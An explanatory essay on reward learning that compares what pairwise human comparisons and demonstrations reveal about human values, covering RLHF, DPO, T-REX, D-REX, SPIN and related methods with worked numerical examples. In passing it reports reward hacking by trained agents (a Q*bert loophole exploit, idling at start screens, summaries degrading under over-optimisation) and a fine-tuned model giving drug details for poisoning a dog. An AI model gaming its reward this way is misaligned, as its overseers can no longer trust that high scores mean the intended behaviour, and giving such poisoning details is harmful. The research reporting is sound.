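# What pairwise human comparisons tell an AI system about human values that demonstrations do not

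## Four kinds of human feedback and three meanings of information

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from what they do and say, without a programmer specifying the goal. A chess program can aim for checkmate, but nobody has a formula for a kind or honest answer, so developers of large language models (programs that produce text one fragment, or token, at a time) rely on people to supply the standard. People can write a good answer themselves, or they can read two answers and pick the better one. Developers commonly collect both, though it is not obvious what the comparisons add, because someone who can write a good answer seems to have already shown what a good answer is.

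Suppose someone is hired to teach an assistant how to reply to a user who has just learned that a biopsy found cancer and writes that they don't know what to do now. There are three candidate replies. Reply A acknowledges the shock, asks what the doctor has explained so far, and offers to help write questions for the next appointment. Reply B opens with five-year survival rates. Reply C promises that everything will turn out fine.

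The teacher can write reply A from scratch. This is a *demonstration*, an example of the wanted behaviour, and sometimes a stronger model writes it instead. Shown replies A and B, the teacher can pick A. This is a *comparison*, a judgement that one of two behaviours is better than the other, and the recorded answer is a *preference label*. Putting A above B and B above C makes a *ranking*, an ordering of three or more behaviours from best to worst. The teacher can also remark that B gives numbers the user hasn't asked for. This is a *critique*, a statement in words about what is good or bad in a behaviour.

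*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) groups rankings with comparisons and defines both as judgements about particular items shown to the judge. It defines a demonstration relative to the whole space of trajectories rather than to particular items. A *trajectory* is an entire course of behaviour (for a language model, a prompt with its full response).

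### Feedback as a choice

Comparing such different signals requires a common form for them. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed that a learner treat each signal as a choice the person made from a set of options, roughly according to a *reward function*. This function gives each behaviour a number, higher for what the person values more. The learner never sees these numbers and has to infer them from the choice.

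That requires a set of options and what Jeon and colleagues call a *grounding*, a map from each option to the behaviour it stands for. The learner needs the grounding because rewards attach to behaviour, and a choice is often something else. Their clearest example is a person switching off a robot. The options are to press the button or to do nothing. Doing nothing maps to the path the robot was about to take, and pressing the button maps to the same path up to that moment, followed by standing still. If the person presses the button, the learner can treat the press as a comparison and conclude that the person prefers the second path to the first.

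The link between choice and reward is then a single formula:

P(choose c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in the set

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c maps to, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At β = 0 the choices are random. In the limit of infinite β, the person always picks the best option, so each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as high a reward as every other option in the set. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that it assumes only that the person falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Real demonstrations rarely fit this model perfectly, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

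Applied to a demonstration, the formula describes a *softmax demonstrator*, who shows each behaviour with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Applied to two items, it becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians had used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(prefer A to B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B)))

Suppose A, B and C are the only possible replies, the teacher's rewards for them are 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. A softmax demonstrator then writes A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The same person picks A 73% of the time when comparing it with B and 88% of the time when comparing it with C.

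A standard way to model a ranking is as a series of choices, first the best of all the items and then the best of those left, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. The closest match for critiques in Jeon and colleagues' scheme is their treatment of spoken instructions. The options are all the sentences the person might have said, and each sentence maps to all the behaviours that fit it, with equal weight. A blank reply fits "Don't lead with survival rates", but a learner that considers what else the teacher could have said can rule it out, because a teacher who wanted a blank reply would have asked for one.

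| Feedback | Options | Does the learner see them? | Behaviour the choice maps to | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every reply the person could have written | No | The reply itself | Softmax over all possible replies |
| Comparison | The two replies on the screen | Yes | The preferred reply | Bradley–Terry |
| Ranking | Every ordering of the replies on the screen | Yes | The replies, in order | Product of softmax choices from a shrinking set |
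| Critique | Every remark the person could have made | No | All replies that fit the remark | Softmax over remarks, using the average reward of the replies that fit |

The third column matters most for comparisons and demonstrations. The options in a comparison are the two items shown, whereas the options in a demonstration are everything the person could have done, and the learner has to supply that set itself. Jeon and colleagues present this as a trade-off. A demonstration is so informative because the person has searched through more possibilities than anyone could list on a screen, but the learner can go wrong in guessing what those possibilities were.

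Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she considered both packs will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. They also simulated the problem on small grids where a robot has to cross squares, some of which contain lava. In one grid, a route existed that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the lava-free route, and it learned a badly wrong reward. When Freedman and colleagues paired correct and mistaken option sets at random, the median loss in performance was zero, so a wrong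 guess often does no harm. In the worst cases, it pushed the learner towards the opposite of the true reward. These toy simulations show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

A related paper, *I Know What You Meant* (2020), describes a novice who struggles to keep a cup upright while guiding a robot arm. A robot that overestimates the novice's skill concludes that the novice meant to spill. The teacher in the cancer example could have the same problem. If she has never comforted anyone in that situation, she may write reply B because survival rates are what she knows how to write about. A learner that assumes she could have written reply A will then infer that she thinks B is better.

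### What the frequency of a choice reveals

A single preference label gives a direction and no distance. It is *ordinal* data, which reveal which item is better, whereas *cardinal* data reveal by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, enough ordinal answers add up to a cardinal one. Write p for the share of times that people prefer item 1 to item 2, and r1 and r2 for the rewards. Dividing p by 1 − p cancels the denominators and leaves exp(β(r1 − r2)), so

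r1 − r2 = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

At β = 1, an even split means no gap, a 73% preference means a gap of 1, 88% means about 2, and 99% about 4.6. These percentages give the gap only in units set by β, so if the judges are twice as reliable (β = 2), the same 73% means a gap of 0.5.

Oddly, this means that mistakes carry information. A judge who never erred would pick A over B every time, whether A was slightly or enormously better, so the choices would not reveal the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues make this point formally, and add that it depends on errors following this particular pattern and on seeing the same pair many times. Neither condition is safe to assume. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that real preference datasets typically contain only one comparison for any given pair of responses, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. In practice,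 a reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs.

Pooling comparisons across people creates a different problem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three judges and three answers. Each judge ranks the answers consistently, but two thirds of the judges prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. With β = 1, the formula converts each majority into a reward gap of 0.69. Under any reward function, the gaps around this loop would sum to zero, but these sum to 2.08. So no single reward function fits the pooled comparisons, although each judge individually has one.

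### How training uses the answers

Three training methods come up throughout the debate. Each one changes the *policy*, the rule by which a person or model chooses what to do. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good replies and adjusts the model to make each reply more probable, token by token. With enough data, this moves the model's distribution of replies towards the demonstrators'. SFT does not estimate a reward or use bad replies.

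*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard process into four stages: SFT, the generation of preference data, reward modelling, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. In the third stage, developers train a *reward model*, a network that estimates the reward function from feedback. They fit it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. In the last stage, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. If the penalty has weight λ, the ideal result gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the SFT model times exp(r/λ). The trained assistant is then a kind of softmax demonstrator,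 weighted towards replies that were already likely under the SFT model.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) exploits that last fact. Since the ideal policy follows from the reward, one can run the relation backwards and write the reward gap between two replies in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

r(A) − r(B) = λ · ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ · ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting model. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train on preferred and rejected pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

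According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), SFT in practice adjusts the model's next-token predictions towards one specific text, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and moves the model away from some kinds of response as well as towards others. The book also describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that follows pretraining, alongside newer methods that reward a model when a program can verify its answer. A program can verify a proof or a piece of code but not a reply to someone with cancer, so cases like this one still need human judgement.

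### Three senses of "information"

Whether comparisons add information to demonstrations depends on what one means by the word, and the literature uses it in at least three ways.

One meaning of information is identifiability. A feature of the reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Suppose a perfect demonstrator always writes reply A. She would do so whether reply B was worth 1 point or minus 50, so we can't tell from any number of her demonstrations whether B is clumsy or cruel. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorems come later, note that this ambiguity is sometimes harmless. If the assistant only ever has to write A, the value of B makes no difference, but it matters if A is unavailable and the assistant has to choose between B and C.

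The second meaning of information is how much a single answer tells the learner. A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. A demonstration picks one reply out of a vast number. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens according to Zeng and colleagues, so there are more than 10^510 possible replies of 100 tokens. Jeon and colleagues measure this information as expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

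These two measures can rank the same feedback in opposite orders. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which reward functions remained possible in a small grid world after different kinds of feedback from an ideal teacher. Demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions after five queries of each kind, but comparisons left the fewest when queries were unlimited.

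Information can also mean what a training method can use, which may be far less than the data contain. The teacher's demonstration of A implies that A beats everything else she could have written, but SFT treats it only as text to imitate. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, tries to recover the rest. It has to approximate a sum over those 10^510 alternatives, whereas the sum in Bradley–Terry has only two terms. Metz and colleagues avoided this sum by turning each demonstration into a comparison, with the expert's behaviour as the winner and random behaviour as the loser. In their experiments, random behaviour worked better as the loser than other imperfect attempts did. Zeng and colleagues ask why developers learn rewards only from preference data, since the mathematics also allows learning them from demonstrations. In their account,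 the two differ only in the options, because a demonstration sets one response against all possible responses and a preference sets it against one other. If only two responses existed, the models would be the same.

The training method affects what a model learns from the same labels. Zeng and colleagues repeat a small example with three possible answers, in which the starting model never gives the third and the only label prefers the first to the second. RLHF produces a model that always gives the first answer. DPO can reach its best possible score with a model that sometimes gives the third, which the label doesn't cover.

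One view is that comparisons reveal things about people's values that no demonstration does, because people can recognise a good reply they could not have written and can mark as bad a reply that no demonstrator would write. A second view is that demonstrations already contain the reward, and comparisons only appear to have an advantage because of training methods that don't use it. A third view is that comparisons reveal too little, because a label records which reply is better but not how much better or why, so scores and critiques have to supply the rest.

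The formulas have no term for who does the judging. A preference label may come from an oncology nurse, a contractor with a page of guidelines, another language model or a fixed rule, and a reward model trains on it the same way in each case.

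## The case that comparisons show what no demonstration shows

Three main arguments support the view that comparisons show something demonstrations don't. First, a demonstration shows one good behaviour but doesn't rank the others. Second, people can recognise good behaviour that they can't produce. Third, a person can compare the learner's own attempts, and so judge mistakes that the learner actually makes.

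### Ordering the failures

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, illustrate the first argument with a task that has three actions. One leads to a good state, and the other two lead to bad states, one far worse than the other. An expert always takes the good action, and a learner can explain this perfectly with a reward of 1 for the good state and 0 for each bad one. The learner then treats a mild failure and a disaster as equally bad, which matters when the good option is unavailable, as with replies B and C in the cancer example. It could have learned which bad state is worse from a single comparison between them.

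There are 3,628,800 ways to order ten replies from best to worst. If a perfect teacher writes one of the ten, only the 362,880 orderings with that reply at the top remain. This rules out more orderings than a single comparison, which would only have halved the number. But the teacher could write the same reply a thousand more times without ruling out any more orderings, whereas 19 well-chosen comparisons would be enough to sort the other nine replies.

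Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. An optimal demonstration implies that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as every other trajectory from the same starting point, and each of those implications is a comparison. A learner that knew the answer to every possible comparison would therefore know everything the demonstrations imply, as well as the order of any two inferior trajectories. The proof assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. A softmax demonstrator, who writes the second-best reply more often than the third-best, reveals some of the order among the inferior replies, and the opposing view starts from this fact.

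Demonstrations also do not rule out a reward function that gives zero to everything. Any behaviour is optimal under that function, including the demonstrated one, so the learner needs another assumption to exclude it. Brown and colleagues note that one strict preference is enough to exclude it. They also calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that each randomly chosen comparison halves the set of wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons would remove 99% of them. They concede that nobody can sample comparisons this way in practice.

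### Recognising what one cannot do

People can often judge movements they can't perform, as most can tell whether a gymnast has landed a backflip though very few can do one. The same is often true when people teach robots. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, writes that human demonstrations to robots are often poor because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to coordinate, and human attention is limited. In one of the experiments, three people wore a lower-body exoskeleton with 12 powered joints and gave feedback, including comparisons, on gaits that differed in step length, step duration and pelvic tilt. A wearer can feel which of two gaits is better without knowing how to move the joints to produce it.

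Comparisons can also be less physically tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who corrected a robot by moving it by hand. The questions showed no sign of taking more mental effort, but with 12 people in each group, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

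The best-known early experiment, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used tasks in which people could recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. Three processes ran at once. A policy acted in a simulated world and learned to maximise predicted reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip, called them equal or skipped the pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the total predicted reward of each clip, and the policy then trained on its updated predictions. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious.

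Christiano and colleagues began with tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a learner given 700 human answers nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro it beat the standard algorithm, because the judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car, while the algorithm could learn little from the game's own score early on. The judges were mostly contractors who needed three to five seconds per answer. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same run.

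The researchers then tried behaviour for which no reward function existed. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do a backflip, land upright and do it again. Another simulated robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and, with no score to check against, judged success by watching. They also had no agent trained on demonstrations to measure these results against. The backflip is good evidence that comparisons can be enough on their own when demonstrations are hard to get, but it doesn't show how much comparisons would add to a demonstration.

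Many researchers built on this design. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses Christiano and colleagues' method for fitting the reward. It also warns that a learner can infer the wrong preferences from people's choices if it models their mistakes incorrectly.

### Judging the learner's own attempts

A robot is passive during a demonstration, as Bıyık points out, but in a comparison it can choose which two trajectories to show and so get information where it is uncertain. With a language model, the developer can sample replies from the current version and have people compare them. Those people then see the model's made-up facts and evasive answers, which good demonstrations don't contain.

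Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the usual training objective for imitation does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. Once the model is writing on its own, it can drift into text unlike anything it saw in training, and the quality of its writing may fall.

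Turning demonstrations into comparisons doesn't fully solve this. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a difficulty in deciding when to stop training a reward model. Demonstrations usually look so different from the agent's own behaviour that the model can easily learn to score them higher. Preferences between two of the agent's own attempts are harder to fit. In the cancer example, a reward model that only has to separate an experienced nurse's reply from a clumsy draft could succeed by rewarding fluent prose. To separate two fluent drafts, one of which promises that everything will be fine, it has to reward something closer to what the judge cares about.

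Christiano and colleagues trained some agents only on comparisons gathered at the beginning, to test what happens when people don't judge new behaviour as the agent learns. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence over and over.

The Pong result also counts against comparisons, though, because the failed agent had learned from them too, only from old ones. Demonstrations can also respond to a learner's mistakes, as the second group's hand corrections did in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The argument therefore supports fresh feedback on current behaviour rather than comparisons in particular. Comparisons do have a practical advantage, since a person can give one in a few seconds without having to do the task.

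Stiennon and colleagues applied this approach to text. They first trained models to imitate short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which served as the demonstrations. They then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries from several sources, including successive versions of their own models, fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained a policy against it. This is essentially the RLHF procedure that later became standard for language models.

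Raters preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, partly because its summaries were longer. After a correction for length, its figure was still about 65%.

If a model trained on demonstrations had learned the raters' standard, we would expect it to give better summaries a higher probability. Stiennon and colleagues also checked this, using pairs of summaries written by the feedback-trained models. The imitating model's probabilities matched the raters' preferences at most half the time, and a larger imitating model was not reliably better. The reward model matched them 62% of the time. It was also sensitive to small changes that matter. When the researchers swapped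 the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher about 97% of the time.

These results don't isolate the effect of comparisons, however. The training data took thousands of hours of paid work, and Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to spend the same amount on high-quality demonstrations. The demonstrations also came from Reddit users, who had written the summaries for their own purposes, while the comparisons came from raters the researchers had trained closely to share their idea of a good summary. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the raters' greater care rather than the form of their feedback. Later experiments that run SFT and DPO on the same data come closer to a fair test.

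The reward model had limits too. When the researchers lightly trained policies to score well on an earlier version of it, the summaries improved. Stronger training made the summaries worse, until that version's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

### Learning from ranked failures

If the order of failures is informative, a learner should be able to work out good behaviour from bad examples alone. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, using a method called T-REX. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 playthroughs by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them from worst to best. Without access to the game's score, a network then learned to give each moment of play a reward, so that higher-ranked playthroughs had higher totals.

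The idea is that whatever increases along the ranking probably matters. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, better games have more missing bricks, so a network can fit the ranking by rewarding missing bricks. This reward doesn't level off at the best example, so an agent that maximises it has reason to keep improving. The best Breakout example scored 32, and the T-REX agent averaged 221. The agent beat the best example in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero, while the best example scored 13,235. A method that imitated the same playthroughs without using the ranking did worse than the average example in every game.

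For most of these tests, however, the rankings came from the true game score, which is much more reliable than a person's judgment. Brown and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the same playthroughs on video. The majority answers matched the true order for between 63% and 88% of pairs, and the resulting agents outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games, a weaker result than with rankings from the true score.

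In another experiment on simulated robots, the researchers dropped the scores and assumed that the agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. This assumed ranking did about as well as the true one on most of the tests, which suggested that a ranking might be valuable even without human judgment.

### Rankings without a judge

The best objection to the case for human comparisons comes from a follow-up later in 2019 by three of the same researchers. In the paper with the three-action example, Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX, which makes its own rankings from unranked demonstrations. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, much as SFT does for language models. It then runs the copy with different amounts of randomness. In the Atari tests, the copy acted at random 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. D-REX ranks every run with less randomness above every run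 with more, and T-REX learns a reward from these rankings. This turned ten unranked demonstrations of each game into 100 ranked ones.

The trained agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks (seven Atari games and two simulated robot tasks). In Enduro, the agent averaged 248 points against a best demonstration of 134. In Q*bert it scored 22,544 against 850, but only by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where the agent averaged −9.5 against a best demonstration of 14. These figures are for the best of three training runs.

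If D-REX needs no judge, where does it get the information about failures? It comes from an assumption that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues support this with a simplified calculation. Suppose each situation has a single best action among many, and the copy chooses it with probability β. If the copy acts at random with probability ε, then

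P(wrong action) ≈ 1 − β(1 − ε)

With β = 0.8, the copy makes the wrong choice 20% of the time without noise, 60% of the time when half its actions are random, and practically always when all of them are. (Here β is the copy's accuracy, not the reliability of a judge.) The researchers also measured performance directly in their test tasks, and it fell almost steadily as they added noise.

The calculation counts mistakes but does not measure how bad they are. As the three-action example showed, one wrong action can be worse than ten others. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the related objection that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex settings. It adds that T-REX and D-REX both train the agent against a fixed reward, so the agent can reach situations that the demonstrations never covered. The Pong experiment with old comparisons showed much the same danger.

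Even in Atari games, noise didn't produce every ordering the learner needed. Brown and colleagues found that some agents would sit at the start screen and collect a small reward for staying alive. To prevent this, they added four recordings per game of a player doing nothing and ranked them below everything else. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing might be the best option in very risky situations. Ranking it last here was a human decision, and effectively a human comparison.

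D-REX does show that people needn't judge every pair. When failure mostly means clumsiness, as it does in many games, an assumption about noise can replace the judge. This also makes T-REX's success better evidence for rankings than for human judgement. But noise only produces certain kinds of failure. Random words would turn a kind reply to the cancer patient into gibberish, and a learner could learn from this that coherent replies are better. They would almost never turn it into a fluent promise that everything will be fine, or into a page of survival rates, so the learner would still not learn which of those is worse. D-REX also has to start from a demonstration that is better than random, and Christiano and colleagues had no demonstration of a backflip.

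## The case that demonstrations already contain the reward

When the teacher writes reply A for the cancer patient, she also passes over the reply an ordinary assistant would have given. The learner can produce that ordinary reply itself and already knows the teacher would pick hers, so it has a comparison without asking her. On this view, the differences between good and ordinary behaviour, collected over thousands of prompts, amount to a reward function. If models trained on demonstrations fall short, the fault lies with SFT, which copies the good replies and ignores the ordinary ones.

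### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported an early result in favour of demonstrations in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, and 43% against GPT-4. More data of the same kind didn't seem to improve quality, which levelled off in tests on a smaller model even when the researchers increased the number of examples 16-fold.

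Zhou and colleagues explained this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small set of demonstrations should be enough, and comparisons would add little.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because DaVinci003 and LIMA started from different pretrained models. LIMA was also weak on harmful requests, as we would expect from the previous section. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with such requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, the model named a drug and listed the tablet sizes.

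The hypothesis has held up only in part. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 1,000 examples from a specific task improved a model far more on maths and multi-step reasoning than LIMA's 1,000 general examples did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what changes after pretraining is style, but argues that reasoning is less superficial.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, objected that nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that can use the model to reach a given score on a task. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. With a model that had only been pretrained, however, the best scores could require programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and further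 training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Adapting a model may therefore take little information, but these results don't show whether that information has to come from demonstrations or comparisons.

LIMA also used ordinary SFT. It suggests that a model can learn a lot from a few demonstrations, but not that demonstrations contain a reward that SFT doesn't use. Testing that requires extracting the reward.

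### Reading a reward from a ratio

Zeng and colleagues describe a demonstrator who starts from some default behaviour and shifts it towards what they value. The reward then follows from the same relation as in DPO, with the demonstrators in place of the model in training. If p(y) is their probability of giving reply y, π₀(y) is the default's, and λ measures how strongly they stick to the default, then

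r(y) = λ · ln(p(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The reward of a reply therefore depends on how much more often demonstrators give it than the default would.

Suppose an ordinary assistant writes reply A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, while demonstrators write A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. With λ = 1, the logarithms of the ratios are 1.9 for A, −0.2 for B and −2.5 for C. C, the false promise, scores well below B, the survival rates, although nobody compared them. This is a good reply to the example with three actions, where the demonstrations couldn't show which of two bad outcomes was worse. But it works only because these demonstrators sometimes write B and C. If they always wrote A, the ratios for B and C would both be zero and would no longer show which was worse.

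The formula also assumes that demonstrators without preferences would write like the ordinary model, so it counts every difference between their writing and the model's as a preference. For example, if the demonstrators happen to be British, the formula rewards British spelling.

In practice, a learner has samples from the demonstrators but not their probabilities, so it has to estimate the reward, for example by finding the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Differentiating that probability gives an update that raises the reward of the demonstrated reply and lowers the average reward of the replies the current model would write. The learner can estimate this average from the model's own samples, which avoids an infeasible sum over more than 10^510 alternatives.

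A learned reward can also help with a known weakness of imitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews a result about a learner that makes mistakes at rate ε in the situations its expert encountered. Over T steps, the best upper bound on its total mistakes grows with T²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and then to more mistakes. If an expert also supplies the right action in the situations the learner reaches, the bound grows only with Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1.

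A reward learned from demonstrations can score the learner's own attempts, though it can't supply the expert's action. The learner can therefore practise in situations the demonstrations never covered. Language models are well suited to this because they can generate as many attempts as needed.

### SPIN: the demonstration beats the model's own sample

The most literal use of the idea is self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts from a model that has been through SFT and proceeds in rounds. The model first writes its own reply y′ to each prompt in the demonstration data. Training then treats the demonstration y as the winner and y′ as the loser, and minimises

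ln(1 + exp(−λ · [ln(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) − ln(p_new(y′)/p_old(y′))]))

where p_old is the model that wrote the samples and p_new is the model in training. This is the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the starting point. The updated model then writes new samples for the next round. There are still preference labels, but they come from a rule that the demonstration always wins.

One example prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration answer is that buses have been the most popular choice, with a caveat about having no current data. The SFT model gave precise percentages, probably made up. After one round of SPIN, its answer had no percentages and included a caveat about lacking recent figures. SPIN used a fault in the model's own writing as a negative example, which SFT can't do.

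Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a model with seven billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts from its SFT data. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, while further SFT on the original data added less than one point. They also trained the same starting model with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. SPIN roughly matched DPO after one round and beat it after two. But the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and maths, so they are a poor test of whether SPIN learned what people prefer.

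SPIN is also limited in that, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, its ideal result can't be better than the demonstrators' replies. They prove that under certain conditions, training settles only when the model's distribution of replies matches the demonstrators'. At that point every ratio is 1 and there is no reward left to learn. SFT aims at the same distribution, and one form of SPIN is provably equivalent to SFT, although SPIN may get closer to the demonstrators in practice.

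### Self-Rewarding PPO: going past the demonstrators

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, keep the ratio as a fixed reward instead of training until it disappears. They first put a pretrained model through SFT, and then define the reward of a reply as

r(y) = ln p_SFT(y) − ln p_pretrained(y)

The SFT model stands in for the demonstrators and the pretrained model for ordinary behaviour, so the method doesn't need a separate reward model. The SFT model then replies to a set of prompts, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains it to score higher. The prompts can be new, since scoring a reply doesn't require a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage over SPIN and also point out that a demonstration isn't always better than the model's own reply.

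The fixed reward takes the model further than SPIN would. With a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the SFT model, the ideal result is

p(y) ∝ p_SFT(y) · (p_SFT(y)/p_pretrained(y))^(1/λ)

With the earlier percentages, an SFT model that matches the demonstrators exactly gives reply A a probability of 70%. At λ = 0.5, one of the values used in the experiments, the method raises this to 99.5%. The method exaggerates whatever SFT changed, which is useful when the change was an improvement, but it would exaggerate a harmless habit or a mistake just as readily.

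For the main test on Mistral-7B, the researchers used a large mix of instruction data for SFT and prompts from another dataset for PPO. They averaged scores for instruction following, maths, graduate-level science questions and conversation.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 21.81 |
| SFT | 29.96 |
| SFT for three times as long | 24.22 |
| SFT, then one round of SPIN | 28.29 |
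| SFT, then Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.43 |

Most of the improvement over SFT was in instruction following and conversation. The maths score rose only from 46.47 to 46.93. SPIN ran for only one round, although Chen and colleagues had found that later rounds helped. Self-Rewarding PPO also trained on extra prompts that SFT did not use, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a reward model trained on preferences, using Llama 3 8B. PPO with that reward model raised accuracy on instruction following from 28.4% after SFT to 31.1%, while their own method reached 41.5%. This gives some support to the view that demonstrations are enough, but they tested only one ready-made reward model and reported its results on only two of the four kinds of task. They also found that their reward generalises poorly if the demonstrations are bad or the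 SFT model has overfitted to them.

### PARED: eight features and a classifier

The most direct attempt to extract a reward appears in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026). Their method, PARED, trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own replies, and uses the classifier's judgement as the reward. The classifier can't read the text. It sees only eight numbers for each reply:

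- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model gives
- the proportions of five topics, which a statistical method finds from the words
- the length of the reply

The classifier is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. If D is its estimated probability that a reply is a demonstration, the reward is ln D. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on this reward, as in RLHF. As the model's replies change, PARED keeps refitting the classifier to distinguish the latest replies from the demonstrations. Because the features have names, a developer can look up what the classifier rewards.

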